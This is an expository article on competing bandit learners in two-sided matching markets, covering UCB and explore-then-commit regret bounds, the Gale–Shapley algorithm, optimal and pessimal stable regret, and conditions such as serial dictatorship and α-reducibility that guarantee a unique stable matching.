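# Competing bandits in shared markets: ranking errors, regret and stable outcomes

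## Background: bandits and stable matching

Competing bandits are learning agents that choose in each round among the same set of options, called arms. An arm can serve only one agent per round and prefers some agents to others, and no agent knows at the start which arms suit it. In a common example, online labour platforms, the agents are employers with a stream of similar tasks and the arms are workers. An employer learns how good a worker is only by hiring them. According to Kong and Li (2023), in *Player-optimal Stable Regret for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets*, Sanmay Das and Emir Kamenica introduced a special case of the problem in 2005 and tested algorithms for it by experiment. Liu, Mania and Jordan (2019) gave the first proofs about how much the agents lose while they learn, in *Competing Bandits in Matching Markets*.

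The study of competing bandits combines two older theories. In bandit theory, a single agent must learn from noisy rewards which arm is best, while matching theory deals with many participants who already know what they want but can't all get it.

### The bandit problem with one agent

The multi-armed bandit problem takes its name from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. A gambler faces a row of these machines and must repeatedly choose which one to play. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces the mathematical problem to a 1933 paper by William Thompson, who was interested in clinical trials, where a doctor must choose one of several treatments for the next patient.

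In the basic version there are K arms and T rounds. In each round the agent picks one arm and receives a reward drawn at random from that arm's probability distribution, which stays the same throughout. The agent does not know the distribution's average value, called the arm's mean. It sees only the reward of the arm it picked and learns nothing about what the other arms would have given. Rewards here lie between 0 and 1.

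Write μ* for the highest mean. The gap of a worse arm, Δ, is μ* minus that arm's own mean. Regret is the difference between what the agent would expect to earn by picking the best arm in all T rounds and what it expects to earn by its actual method. Since every pick of a worse arm costs exactly that arm's gap, regret has a simple form:

regret = sum over the worse arms of (gap × expected number of picks)

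An agent that picks the best arm has no regret for that round, even if it draws a poor reward. Regret is judged by how the total grows with the number of rounds, T. If the total grows in proportion to T, the average loss per round stays the same however long the agent plays, but if it grows more slowly than T (sublinearly), the average shrinks towards zero.

Suppose arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and arm 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and both otherwise give 0. An agent tries each arm once and from then on always picks the arm with the higher average so far. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, arm 1 gives 0 on its trial and arm 2 gives 1. Arm 1's average is then 0 and arm 2's average always stays above 0, so the agent never returns to arm 1. It loses 0.1 per round on average from then on, and further experience with arm 2 can't reveal the mistake. An agent that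 alternates between the arms keeps trying both, but it loses 0.05 per round on average for as long as it continues. An agent therefore has to both explore, by picking arms to learn about them, and exploit, by using what it has learned. These aims compete because the agent can pick only one arm per round.

### Explore-then-commit

The simplest workable method puts all the exploration first. Explore-then-commit (ETC) goes as follows:

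1. Try each of the K arms h times.
2. Compute the average reward of each arm.
3. Pick the arm with the highest average in every remaining round.

With two arms, the first step adds hΔ to the regret, because h of the trials go to the worse arm. Afterwards the agent loses either nothing or Δ in every round, depending on whether the two averages are in the right order. The probability of the wrong order falls exponentially as hΔ² grows. Committing to the worse arm can add almost TΔ to the regret, so this probability should be roughly proportional to 1/T. An h of order (log T)/Δ² is enough to achieve this, and the total regret is then of order (log T)/Δ.

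The right h depends on the gap Δ, but an agent that does not know the means does not know Δ either. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) analyzes the case where h may depend only on T and K. After h trials the averages are, almost certainly, within about √(2 log T/h) of the true means. If the worse arm still has the higher average, its gap is at most twice that amount. Regret is then at most of the order of h + T√(log T/h). This bound is smallest when h is about T^(2/3), which makes regret about T^(2/3) as well, both up to a logarithmic factor. That is still sublinear, but for a million rounds T^(2/3) is 10,000, while log T is about 14.

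A better remedy is to use the observed rewards to determine when exploration ends. Around each average the agent draws a confidence interval, a range that very probably contains the true mean and that narrows with every trial. The agent tries the arms in turn until one arm's interval lies entirely below another's, then drops the lower arm for good. This method, called successive elimination, does not require knowing Δ, and Slivkins proves that its regret is again on the order of log T/Δ for each worse arm.

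### Upper confidence bounds

The upper confidence bound method (UCB) has no separate phase of exploration. In round t the agent gives every arm a score:

UCB = average reward so far + √(3 log t / (2n))

Here n is the number of times the agent has tried the arm, and log is the natural logarithm. An arm with no trials has an infinite score, so the agent tries every arm once. After that it repeatedly picks the arm with the highest score, observes the reward, and updates that arm's average and count. Liu and colleagues use this formula for their agents.

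The second term is a margin for error. It shrinks as the agent tries the arm more often and grows slowly with t while the agent doesn't try it. Suppose after 100 rounds arm 1 has an average of 0.60 from 90 trials and arm 2 an average of 0.45 from 10 trials. The margins are about 0.28 and 0.83, the scores are 0.88 and 1.28, and the agent picks arm 2. Arm 2 has the lower average, but ten trials are too few to rule out that it is the better arm. Slivkins explains that an arm can score high because its average is high or because the agent has hardly tried it, and both are good reasons to pick it.

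The logarithm in the regret comes out of a short calculation. Assume first that every average lies within its margin of the true mean.

- The score of the best arm is then at least μ*.
- The average of a worse arm is at most its mean plus one margin, so its score is at most its mean plus two margins.
- The agent picks the worse arm only if its score is the higher one. Two margins must therefore be at least as large as the gap: 2√(3 log T/(2n)) ≥ Δ.
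- Solving for n gives n ≤ 6 log T/Δ².

So the agent picks a worse arm about 6 log T/Δ² times and rarely picks it again. Rounds in which an average falls outside its margin are rare and add only a constant to this count. Liu and colleagues bound the expected number of picks by 5 + 6 log T/Δ². Each pick adds Δ to the regret, so the regret from that arm is at most 5Δ + 6 log T/Δ.

The bound divides by the gap because halving the gap quadruples the number of trials that the agent needs to tell the arms apart, but only halves the loss from each mistake. The total loss therefore doubles. For the arms with means 0.6 and 0.5, the main term of the bound is about 691 after 100,000 rounds and 829 after a million. An agent that alternates between the arms would lose 5,000 and 50,000 over the same periods.

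The constants 3 and 6 apply to rewards between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues' model allows noisier rewards, with a spread comparable to that of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Such rewards require a margin twice as wide, which raises the 6 to 24 but does not change the dependence on T and Δ.

In Thompson sampling, another well-known method, the agent keeps a probability distribution over each arm's mean, draws one value from each distribution, and picks the arm with the highest draw. Kong and Li cite proofs that ETC, UCB and Thompson sampling methods can all achieve regret of order log T/Δ with one agent.

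No method that does well on every bandit problem can have regret that grows more slowly than log T. Lai and Robbins proved this in 1985, and Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give a version of the argument for rewards of 0 or 1. Suppose there is a second world with the same two arms, except that arm 2 has a mean slightly above 0.6. An agent that has tried arm 2 only a few times cannot tell which world it is in. If it neglects arm 2 too much in the first world, it will also neglect it too often in the second, where arm 2 is the best arm. A method that does well in both worlds must therefore keep returning to arm 2, in the long run at least about 49 log T times. The calculation for UCB gives an upper bound of 600 log T picks, which grows at the same rate but is about twelve times larger. A narrower margin and a finer analysis remove most of that difference.

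When the gap is tiny, the bound 6 log T/Δ becomes too large to be informative. But a lone agent's regret can never exceed TΔ, so an error that is very hard to detect also loses very little reward. The smaller of these two bounds is largest when Δ is about √(6 log T/T), which is roughly 0.009 for a million rounds. Even at that gap, the regret from a worse arm is at most about 9,100, apart from the small constant. This limit depends on the agent that makes the error also being the one that loses the reward.

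### Stable matchings

A matching market has N agents and K arms. Each agent ranks the arms, and each arm ranks the agents; an arm's ranking is called its priority order. The rankings have no ties, and every agent and arm prefers any partner to none. Most work on competing bandits also assumes that N is at most K, so that every agent can have an arm. A matching gives each agent at most one arm and each arm at most one agent. Matching theory uses only the order of the preferences, so an agent that slightly prefers arm 1 to arm 2 is treated the same as one that strongly prefers it.

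Stable matching theory goes back to the 1962 paper *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (reprinted as Gale and Shapley, 2013). Gale and Shapley asked what a good assignment of students to colleges would be when not everybody can be pleased. They required at minimum that no student and college both have a reason to break the assignment. Similarly, an agent and an arm form a blocking pair if they are not partners and each prefers the other to what it has now. An arm without a partner prefers any agent to staying unmatched. A matching is stable if it has no blocking pair.

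Gale and Shapley illustrate the conflict of interests with the smallest market that has one:

| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | arm 1 | arm 2 |
| Agent 2 | arm 2 | arm 1 |
| Arm 1 | agent 2 | agent 1 |
| Arm 2 | agent 1 | agent 2 |

There are only two ways to give everyone a partner. The first matches agent 1 with arm 1 and agent 2 with arm 2. Both arms would rather swap, but both agents have their first choice, so there is no blocking pair and the matching is stable. The second matches agent 1 with arm 2 and agent 2 with arm 1. Both agents would now rather swap, but both arms have their first choice, so this matching is also stable. The first matching is best for the agents and worst for the arms, and the second is the reverse, so stability alone doesn't determine which to choose.

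### The Gale–Shapley algorithm

It is not obvious that a stable matching exists in every market. Gale and Shapley proved that one always does, by giving a procedure that finds it:

1. Each agent proposes to its first choice.
2. Each arm with several proposals keeps the agent that stands highest in its priority order and rejects the others. The acceptance is provisional.
3. Each rejected agent proposes to the next arm on its list. Each arm compares the new proposals with the agent it is holding, keeps the best and rejects the rest.
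4. When a round passes without a rejection, the provisional pairs become final.

In the two-agent market, the procedure takes one round. Agent 1 proposes to arm 1 and agent 2 to arm 2. Each arm holds its only proposal, so everyone has a partner, and the result is the matching that the agents like best. If the arms propose instead, arm 1 proposes to agent 2 and arm 2 to agent 1. Each agent receives only one proposal, and the result is the matching that the arms like best.

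A market with three agents, from Roth (2007), in *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms*, puts the rejections to work. Agent 1 ranks the arms 2, 1, 3, while agents 2 and 3 both rank them 1, 2, 3. Arms 1 and 3 rank the agents 1, 2, 3, and arm 2 ranks them 3, 1, 2. With the agents proposing, the run looks like this:

| Round | New proposals | Rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | agent 1 to arm 2; agents 2 and 3 to arm 1 | arm 1 rejects agent 3 |
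| 2 | agent 3 to arm 2 | arm 2 rejects agent 1 |
| 3 | agent 1 to arm 1 | arm 1 rejects agent 2 |
| 4 | agent 2 to arm 2 | arm 2 rejects agent 2 |
| 5 | agent 2 to arm 3 | none |

Agent 1 ends with arm 1, agent 2 with arm 3 and agent 3 with arm 2. Because arm 1 rejected agent 3, agent 2 eventually lost the arm it had held since the first round.

The outcome is stable because an arm only ever replaces its current agent with one it prefers. If an agent prefers some arm to the one it ends with, it must have proposed to that arm earlier, and the arm must have rejected it for an agent it prefers. The arm ends with that agent or a better one, so it does not prefer the agent it rejected to its final match.

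The procedure also has to stop, since no agent proposes to the same arm twice. With N agents, no agent proposes to an arm below its Nth choice. Once an arm has rejected an agent, it always holds one of the other N − 1 agents, so at most N − 1 arms can reject the same agent. Kong and Li use this fact to bound the procedure at N² steps. An agent's ranking below its Nth choice therefore never affects the result.

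A market can have many stable matchings, including some that fall between the best and the worst for each side. Gale and Shapley give an example with three participants on each side in which one stable matching gives everybody their second choice. Whichever side proposes, each of its members gets the best partner it has in any stable matching, and each member of the other side gets its worst stable partner. The arm that an agent receives when the agents propose is its agent-optimal match, and the arm it receives when the arms propose is its agent-pessimal match. In the two-agent market, agent 1's optimal match is arm 1 and its pessimal match is arm 2. The two matches are the same for every agent exactly when the market has only one stable matching. The regret of competing agents is later measured against these two matches.

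"Optimal" here means best among stable matchings. In the three-agent market, agents 1 and 3 each get their second choice, which is the other's first choice. If they swapped, both would gain and agent 2 would be no worse off. But arm 1 would then be matched with agent 3 and would form a blocking pair with agent 2. Roth uses the example to show that an unstable matching can be better for some agents than the agent-optimal one and worse for none.

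Real markets use versions of this procedure. Most American doctors get their first jobs through a clearing house that adopted similar ideas in the early 1950s, a decade before Gale and Shapley's paper, and Roth describes later adaptations for public schools in New York and Boston. Participants in each case submit rankings, so the procedure assumes that they already know their preferences. *A Survey on Bandit Learning in Matching Markets* (2025) describes this assumption as often unrealistic. In its example, the online labour market, employers are unsure how to rank workers and can find out only by working with them repeatedly.

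## What happens when several agents choose the same arm

The competing-bandits model places the bandit problem inside a matching market. N agents face the same K arms for T rounds, with N at most K. Each pair of an agent i and an arm j has its own mean reward, μ(i, j). The means are positive and fixed, and no two arms have the same mean for the same agent. Each arm has a fixed priority order over the agents. In the basic model only the agents have to learn their preferences, although in some later work the arms do too.

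One round goes as follows:

1. Every agent chooses an arm, at the same time as the others and without knowing their choices.
2. Each chosen arm goes to the agent that stands highest in its priority order among those that chose it.
3. That agent receives a random reward with mean μ(i, j).
4. Every other agent that chose the arm receives 0 and learns nothing about what the arm would have given it.

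If two or more agents choose the same arm, there is a conflict, and all of them except one lose it.

On labour platforms such as Upwork or Amazon Mechanical Turk, employers choose among workers, and the reward measures how well a worker did the job, for example whether they labelled a picture correctly. A worker with several offers takes only the one they like best, perhaps because it pays more. Liu and colleagues point out that when the arms are resources, the priority order can reflect how good each agent is at securing them rather than anyone's preferences.

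Suppose employers 1 and 2 both make an offer to worker 1, who prefers employer 2, while employer 3 hires worker 2. Employer 1 has hired worker 1 eight times and received six correct labels, an average of 0.75. After it loses the conflict, its average is still 0.75 from eight trials. A lone agent that picks a bad arm at least improves its estimate of that arm. Employer 1 gets neither work nor information, although it could have tried worker 3, whom nobody chose.

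An employer has to learn both how good a worker is and whether the worker will accept its offers. Acceptance depends on what the other employers do, and they are still learning too. A worker who is taken today may be free next week if the employer that hired them has found someone better.

### What an agent can observe

How hard this is depends on what an agent sees after each round. Liu and colleagues distinguish three settings:

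| Setting | Who decides which arm an agent tries | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | the platform, using the agents' rankings | its own reward |
| All matches visible | the agent | which agent got each arm, and its own reward if it got one |
| Own conflicts only | the agent | whether it got the arm, and its own reward if it did |

In none of them does an agent see another agent's rewards.

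A central platform prevents conflicts by never assigning one arm to two agents. But Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2020) argue in *Bandit Learning in Decentralized Matching Markets* that most online marketplaces work without a central clearing house. Sankararaman, Basu and Sankararaman (2021) add in *Dominate or Delete* that sending rankings to a central body puts privacy at risk, and that agents may submit false rankings.

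Liu, Ruan and colleagues study the setting with visible matches and assume that every agent knows which agents each arm prefers to it. An agent without this knowledge can start by assuming that every arm ranks it first. Each time it loses a conflict, it learns of a rival that the arm prefers. The researchers calculate that this adds at most K × N² conflicts, or 1,000 in a market of ten agents and ten arms, regardless of the number of rounds.

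An agent that sees only its own conflicts has less information. If employer 1 loses worker 1, it can't tell whether the winner has settled on that worker or was just trying them out. Maheshwari, Mazumdar and Sastry (2022), in *Decentralized, Communication- and Coordination-free Learning in Structured Matching Markets*, nevertheless defend this setting as the realistic one for large markets, where no agent can keep track of everybody else's matches. A proposer in the Gale–Shapley algorithm also uses only information about its own conflicts.

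How useful the same feedback is can depend on what the agents may arrange beforehand. Sankararaman and colleagues let agents see only their own conflicts, but the agents agree on a protocol before the first round and keep a common count of rounds, so they can signal to each other by causing conflicts on purpose. Maheshwari and colleagues rule out any such coordination.

Chen, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Decentralized Dynamic Stable Matching*, also remove the common clock and let agents arrive and leave unannounced. They use a small example to show why acceptances and rejections are then so uninformative, even to agents that know their own preferences. In labour-market terms, employers 1 and 2 both prefer worker 1 to worker 2, while worker 1 prefers employer 1 and worker 2 prefers employer 2. The stable matching pairs employer 1 with worker 1 and employer 2 with worker 2. If employer 1 leaves,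 employer 2 should move to worker 1, but worker 2 keeps accepting employer 2's offers as before. Employer 2 can find out that worker 1 is free only by making worker 1 an offer, and if employer 1 is still there, employer 2 wastes the round.

### From simulations to proofs

*Two-Sided Bandits and the Dating Market* (Das and Kamenica, 2005) introduced the problem as a model of dating. It simulated five women and five men who went on repeated dates and learned how much they liked each other. All the women had the same true ranking of the men, and all the men had the same true ranking of the women, so the only stable matching paired the best with the best, the second with the second, and so on.

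The women made the offers, so they correspond to the agents. Each woman kept two estimates for each man: how much she would enjoy a date with him and how likely he was to accept. She normally asked the man with the highest product of the two, but sometimes asked another at random, with a probability that shrank over time. Das and Kamenica compared three ways of forming the couples. Under the first, everybody submitted rankings to a central Gale–Shapley procedure. Under the second, each woman made one offer and each man chose among all the offers he received. Under the third, offers reached a man one at a time, and he had to answer each before seeing the next.

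They ran 500 simulations of 30,000 rounds for each setting. The share that settled on the stable matching was:

| Initial probability of a random choice | Central procedure | Offers compared together | Offers answered one by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 31.8% | 5.0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 78.8% | 9.6% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 99.8% | 22.4% |

Das and Kamenica concluded that most of the instability came from outdated beliefs about who would accept whom. Noisy dates had a smaller effect. With an initial probability of 0.4, making the noise four times as large lowered the stable share under the second procedure only from 65.8% to 60.0%. In one run, the second-best man was at first paired with the best woman and turned down everyone else, so the other women learned not to ask him. When the best woman later left him for a better man, the others still expected him to refuse, and he ended up with the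 lowest-ranked woman.

Instability also benefited some participants. When offers were compared together and the initial probability was 0.1, the lowest-ranked woman earned 0.69 more per round than she would have in the stable matching, while each of the other four earned less.

These simulations covered a few markets with one learning rule, and their results were not guaranteed to hold in any other market. For their proofs, Liu and colleagues simplified the problem by fixing the arms' priority orders, and generalized it by letting preferences differ between agents and priority orders differ between arms. Most later work builds on this version, which is set out at the start of this section.

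### Two problems with similar names

Multi-player bandits are an older problem with a different rule for conflicts. They are motivated by cognitive radio, in which devices look for channels that licensed users have left idle. If two devices transmit on one channel at once, they may block each other completely. Liu and Zhao (2009), in *Distributed Learning in Multi-Armed Bandit with Multiple Players*, consider two rules: either nobody who chose the arm gets a reward, or they share it in some way. The first rule became standard. Boursier and Perchet (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-player Bandits*, describe competing bandits as nearly the same model, except that arms have preferences and reward the agent they rank highest among those that chose them.

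When agents that choose the same arm all get no reward, every agent can harm every other. When arms have priority orders, an agent that every arm ranks first never loses a conflict and can behave as if it were alone, so only lower-ranked agents lose rewards to conflicts.

Research on multi-player bandits also normally has a different target, which is the largest combined reward that any matching could give the agents. Suppose agent 1 has means of 0.6 and 0.5 for arms 1 and 2, agent 2 has means of 0.9 and 0.1, and both arms prefer agent 1. The largest total is 1.4, with agent 1 on arm 2 and agent 2 on arm 1, but agent 1 and arm 1 would then form a blocking pair. The only stable matching pairs agent 1 with arm 1 and agent 2 with arm 2, for a total of 0.7.

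The rule that all colliding agents lose is still used when arms have no preferences. *Bandit Learning in Housing Markets* (Lin, 2025) studies agents who each start out owning a house and learn which house they prefer by trying others. The houses have no preferences over agents, so if several agents request the same house, none of them gets it. The goal is an allocation that no group of agents could improve on by trading among themselves.

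The other problem is also called "competing bandits". *Competing bandits* (Mansour, Slivkins and Wu, 2017) studies two firms that each run a bandit algorithm, such as two search engines that try out different results. Users arrive one at a time and pick a firm, and a firm learns only from the users who pick it. Both firms can use the same arm without interfering with each other, but they compete for users, who may leave a firm that experiments on them. If every user goes to the firm with the higher expected reward, each firm does best by never exploring on purpose. A follow-up, *Competing Bandits: The Perils of Exploration Under Competition* (2020), finds that firms explore better when some users come to them regardless. Neither result applies to agents in a matching market, because they have no customers to lose.

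### Why agents cannot each run UCB on their own

The simplest plan for a market without a platform is for each agent to run UCB as if it were alone and to record every lost conflict as a reward of 0. Sankararaman and colleagues show with two agents and two arms why this works badly. The mean rewards are as follows, where ε is a small positive number:

| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
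| Agent 2 | 1 | ε |

Both arms prefer agent 1. In the only stable matching, agent 1 gets arm 1 and agent 2 gets arm 2, so agent 2's regret is its loss compared with earning ε per round.

Agent 1 wins every conflict, and its gap is 1/2. By the bound for a lone agent, it picks arm 2 at most about 340 times on average in a million rounds, and arm 1 in the rest. Agent 2 therefore loses almost every time it tries arm 1. It records a zero for each loss, so it estimates arm 1's mean at about 0, even though arm 1 is its best arm.

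From agent 2's point of view, arm 2 is now the better arm by only ε. Its UCB score for arm 2 settles close to ε. Its score for arm 1 is about 0 plus the margin √(3 log T/(2n)), where n is the number of times it has tried arm 1. Agent 2 keeps returning to arm 1 until this margin has fallen to about ε, which takes

n ≈ 3 log T/(2ε²)

attempts. Each of them costs ε, the reward it could have had from arm 2, so the total loss is about 3 log T/(2ε). For a million rounds and ε = 0.1, this rough calculation gives 2,100 lost conflicts and a regret of 210. Halving ε to 0.05 gives 8,300 conflicts and a regret of 410. Sankararaman and colleagues reach the same order, log T/ε, from a general lower bound for bandits. Their own algorithm, in which agents stop choosing arms that higher-ranked agents seem to have settled on, keeps agent 2's regret at order log T even as ε approaches zero.

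Agent 2 learns too slowly, although its regret still grows only logarithmically and can never exceed εT. Twenty lost conflicts in a row would be strong evidence that agent 1 holds arm 1, whatever the value of ε. Agent 2 needs thousands because it treats each loss as one more noisy measurement of the arm's quality.

Independent UCB can do even worse when every agent in a conflict loses. Boursier and Perchet report that it performed well on average in experiments with multi-player bandits, but that its regret grew in proportion to T in some runs. Two agents with identical records compute identical scores, choose the same arm and both record a zero, so their records stay identical and they choose the same arm again. A priority order prevents this repetition because one of the two always wins.

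Agent 2 could instead discard its lost conflicts, because they contain no information about the arm's reward. In this example, that is a worse mistake. Agent 2 gets arm 1 only in the few rounds when agent 1 tries arm 2, and it observes a mean reward of 1 in those rounds. Lost conflicts never lower its score for arm 1, so it chooses arm 1 in nearly every round and nearly always loses. Its regret is close to εT.

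An agent that loses a conflict therefore learns something about whether it can get the arm, but nothing about what the arm is worth to it. Maheshwari and colleagues base their method on this distinction. An agent updates its estimate of an arm's value only after a successful pick, while a separate record of wins and losses determines how likely it is to try the arm.

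## Measuring an agent's loss against a stable match

A lone agent's loss is measured against its best arm, but this comparison stops being useful once other agents have priority for that arm. In the two-agent market that Sankararaman and colleagues use as a counterexample to independent UCB, agent 1 holds the arm that both agents like best, so agent 2 can earn little more than ε per round from arm 2. Measured against its favourite arm, which has a mean reward of 1, agent 2 loses about 1 − ε per round. It would lose as much if it had known every mean and priority order from the start, so its regret would grow in proportion to T however well it learned.

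A better yardstick is an arm that the agent could actually keep. In a stable matching, every arm that an agent likes better than its own has a partner that the arm prefers to that agent. Basu, Sankararaman and Sankararaman (2021), in *Beyond log^2(T) Regret for Decentralized Bandits in Matching Markets*, defend the benchmark by considering agents that already know all the preferences and each try to earn as much as possible. In a single round, such agents are in equilibrium if none of them can gain by changing its choice alone. Their equilibria are exactly the stable matchings:

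- In a stable matching, an agent that switches to an arm it likes better loses the conflict and gets 0.
- If the agents' choices do not produce a stable matching, either some agent has no arm or there is a blocking pair. An agent without an arm can switch to a free one, because there are at least as many arms as agents. An agent in a blocking pair can switch to the arm that prefers it.

### Optimal and pessimal stable regret

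A market can have several stable matchings, so Liu and colleagues define two measures. Both compare agent i's expected reward over T rounds with the reward from one fixed arm:

optimal stable regret = T × μ(i, agent-optimal match) − expected total reward

pessimal stable regret = T × μ(i, agent-pessimal match) − expected total reward

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

optimal − pessimal = T × (mean of agent-optimal match − mean of agent-pessimal match)

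The right-hand side is never negative, so optimal regret is at least as large as pessimal regret. Kong and Li point out that any upper bound on optimal regret is therefore also an upper bound on pessimal regret. The reverse does not hold, because the difference between the measures grows in proportion to T when the two matches are different arms.

In the two-agent market from the background, each agent's first choice is its optimal match and its second choice is its pessimal match. Suppose the first choice has a mean reward of 0.9 and the second 0.6, and agent 1 gets its second choice in each of 10,000 rounds. Its expected total reward is 6,000, so its pessimal regret is 6,000 − 6,000 = 0 and its optimal regret is 9,000 − 6,000 = 3,000. If it kept getting its second choice for a million rounds, its optimal regret would grow to 300,000 while its pessimal regret stayed at 0.

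If a theorem limits pessimal regret to 100 over the 10,000 rounds, optimal regret could still be as high as 3,100, whereas a limit of 100 on optimal regret would guarantee a pessimal regret of −2,900 or lower. Liu and colleagues still need pessimal regret, the weaker measure, because they found a natural way to run a platform under which optimal regret can grow in proportion to T.

Both measures count two kinds of loss. An agent can get an arm that is worse than the benchmark, or it can lose a conflict and get nothing:

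regret = sum over arms (benchmark mean − arm's mean) × expected number of rounds with the arm + benchmark mean × expected number of lost conflicts

Agent 1's regret relative to its optimal match is 0.3 in a round with arm 2 and 0.9 in a round where it loses a conflict. Exploring a second-best arm therefore adds much less regret than repeatedly choosing an arm that another agent holds.

### Why regret can be negative

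A lone agent can't have negative regret, because its benchmark is its best arm and no strategy can earn more on average. In a market, an agent's benchmark is its stable match, and it may prefer several other arms. Each round in which it gets one of them reduces its total regret.

An agent's regret can be negative while other agents are still learning. For example, if ε = 0.1 and a platform first assigns each arm to each agent 100 times, agent 2 from the start of this section earns about 100 from arm 1 and 10 from arm 2. Its stable match, arm 2, would have given it about 20 over those 200 rounds, so its regret is about −90. Agent 2 gains because it gets arm 1 while agent 1 tries arm 2.

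Liu and colleagues saw the same effect in a simulation in which all 20 agents ranked the arms the same way and all the arms ranked the agents the same way. The lowest-ranked agent had negative regret. Its stable match was the worst arm, and the platform prevented conflicts, so the other agents' mistakes could only help it.

The size of such gains depends on how the other agents learn. Liu and colleagues studied a platform that applies the Gale–Shapley algorithm to the agents' rankings in every round. They proved that if all agents but one rank arms by UCB, the remaining agent's total gain over its optimal match grows at most logarithmically with T, whatever rankings it submits. An agent can hold an arm better than its optimal match only in an unstable matching, and at least one blocking pair then involves another agent. The other agent has ranked its current arm above a better one that would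 accept it. Each such round gives the other agent another observation of the overrated arm, so it cannot keep making the mistake for long. In Das and Kamenica's dating simulations, by contrast, such gains could last because many markets settled on unstable matchings.

Pessimal regret can be far below zero even when no agent makes a mistake. If both agents in the two-agent market get their optimal match for 10,000 rounds, each has an optimal regret of 0 and a pessimal regret of −3,000.

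Regret measures reward, so an agent can have no regret in an unstable matching. If agents 1 and 3 swap their stable matches in Roth's three-agent market from the background, both have negative regret in every round and agent 2 has zero regret, although the swap creates a blocking pair. In *Two-Sided Time-Independent Regret for Matching Markets with Limited Interviews*, Mirfakhar, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore prove separately that their learning method reaches a stable matching. Other researchers measure a matching's instability directly.

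### When the two measures coincide

The two measures are equal for an agent whose optimal and pessimal matches are the same arm, and so for every agent if there is only one stable matching. They can also be equal for some agents but not others. Gutin, Neary and Yeo (2021), in *Unique stable matchings*, give an example with three workers and three firms in which worker 1 has the same firm in both stable matchings, while the other two workers swap firms.

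Anyone who knows all the preferences can test whether there is only one stable matching by running the Gale–Shapley algorithm twice, once with each side proposing, and checking that the results agree. Competing agents can't run this test in advance because they still have to learn their own preferences. Instead, the proofs for several learning methods for markets without a platform assume that the preferences follow a pattern that guarantees uniqueness.

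### Serial dictatorship

The most restrictive of these patterns is serial dictatorship, in which all arms rank the agents in the same order, though the agents may rank the arms differently. The highest-ranked agent gets its favourite arm, the next agent gets its favourite among the remaining arms, and so on. Stability forces each of these assignments, so there is only one stable matching.

Sankararaman and colleagues defend this assumption with the example of a platform that gives every worker a universal rating. The workers are the agents, the tasks are the arms, and each task goes to the highest-rated worker who asks for it. They also mention scheduling computing jobs on servers. When agents know their preferences and choose in a fixed order, none of them gains by misstating those preferences, and no agent can be made better off without making another worse off.

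The assumption suits a platform that imposes a single ranking. It is much less plausible when the arms are people who choose for themselves, since one worker may care most about pay and another about familiar tasks.

### α-reducible markets

If some agents and arms leave a market, the rest form a sub-market. A market is α-reducible if every sub-market contains an agent and an arm that are each other's first choice among those present. Serial dictatorship is a special case, because the highest-ranked agent present and its favourite among the arms present always form such a pair.

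Suppose an employer and a worker share the value of a job equally, so that both prefer the partner with whom they produce more. The table gives the mean reward of each pair, and the arms rank the agents by the same numbers:

| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Agent 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Agent 3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

All three arms have different priority orders, so this is not a serial dictatorship. But whoever leaves, the pair with the highest remaining number are each other's first choice, which makes the market α-reducible. Its stable matching takes three steps to build:

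1. Agent 1 and arm 1 are each other's first choice. They must be partners in every stable matching, since they would otherwise form a blocking pair. Remove both.
2. Agent 3 liked arm 1 best, but arm 1 has gone. Agent 3 and arm 2 are now each other's first choice. Remove both.
3. Agent 2 and arm 3 remain and become partners.

Agent 2's stable match is its least preferred arm. Both regret measures therefore compare its reward with 0.3 per round, although its favourite arm would give it 0.6. Maheshwari and colleagues prove that in every α-reducible market, the arms an agent prefers to its stable match all leave in earlier steps. For example, the two arms that agent 2 prefers go to agents 1 and 3.

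Clark shows in *The Uniqueness of Stable Matchings* that a market is α-reducible if and only if the market and each of its sub-markets have a unique stable matching. An α-reducible market therefore still has only one stable matching when any agents or arms leave.

Maheshwari and colleagues call the assumption realistic, mainly because it covers several familiar patterns. One is Clark's no crossing condition, which requires that the agents can be placed in one line and the arms in another so that, whenever two agents disagree about which of two arms is better, the agent nearer the front prefers the arm nearer the front. The same must hold for arms choosing between agents. Clark argues that a person's characteristics affect both how attractive they are to others and whom they find attractive. An employer with difficult tasks, for instance, may both prefer specialists and appeal to them. This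 suggests that preferences will have some order, but a few people with unusual tastes are enough to break the condition.

### The α-condition

A weaker requirement comes from Karpov (2019), in *A necessary and sufficient condition for uniqueness consistency*, and Basu and colleagues use it under the name α-condition. It requires a stable matching and two lines:

- The agents stand in a line in which each prefers its own match to the matches of all the agents behind it, and to any arm without a partner.
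- The arms that have partners stand in a line in which each prefers its own partner to the partners of all the arms behind it.

In an α-reducible market, the order in which the pairs leave works for both lines. The α-condition allows the two lines to put the pairs in different orders, and then there may be no agent and arm that are each other's first choice. The following market is an example:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
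|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | arm 1 | arm 2 | arm 3 |
| Agent 2 | arm 2 | arm 1 | arm 3 |
| Agent 3 | arm 1 | arm 3 | arm 2 |
| Arm 1 | agent 2 | agent 1 | agent 3 |
| Arm 2 | agent 3 | agent 2 | agent 1 |
| Arm 3 | agent 3 | agent 2 | agent 1 |

The only stable matching pairs each agent with the arm of the same number. The order 1, 2, 3 works for the agents because agents 1 and 2 get their first choices and agent 3 is last. The arms need a different order, such as 3, 2, 1, because arm 3 gets its first choice, arm 2 prefers agent 2 to agent 1, and arm 1 is last.

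According to Karpov's theorem, the α-condition holds exactly when the stable matching is unique and stays unique after any set of matched pairs leaves. Basu and colleagues argue that this robustness is desirable in large, changing markets such as TaskRabbit and Instacart, and that the condition allows workers to rank employers differently.

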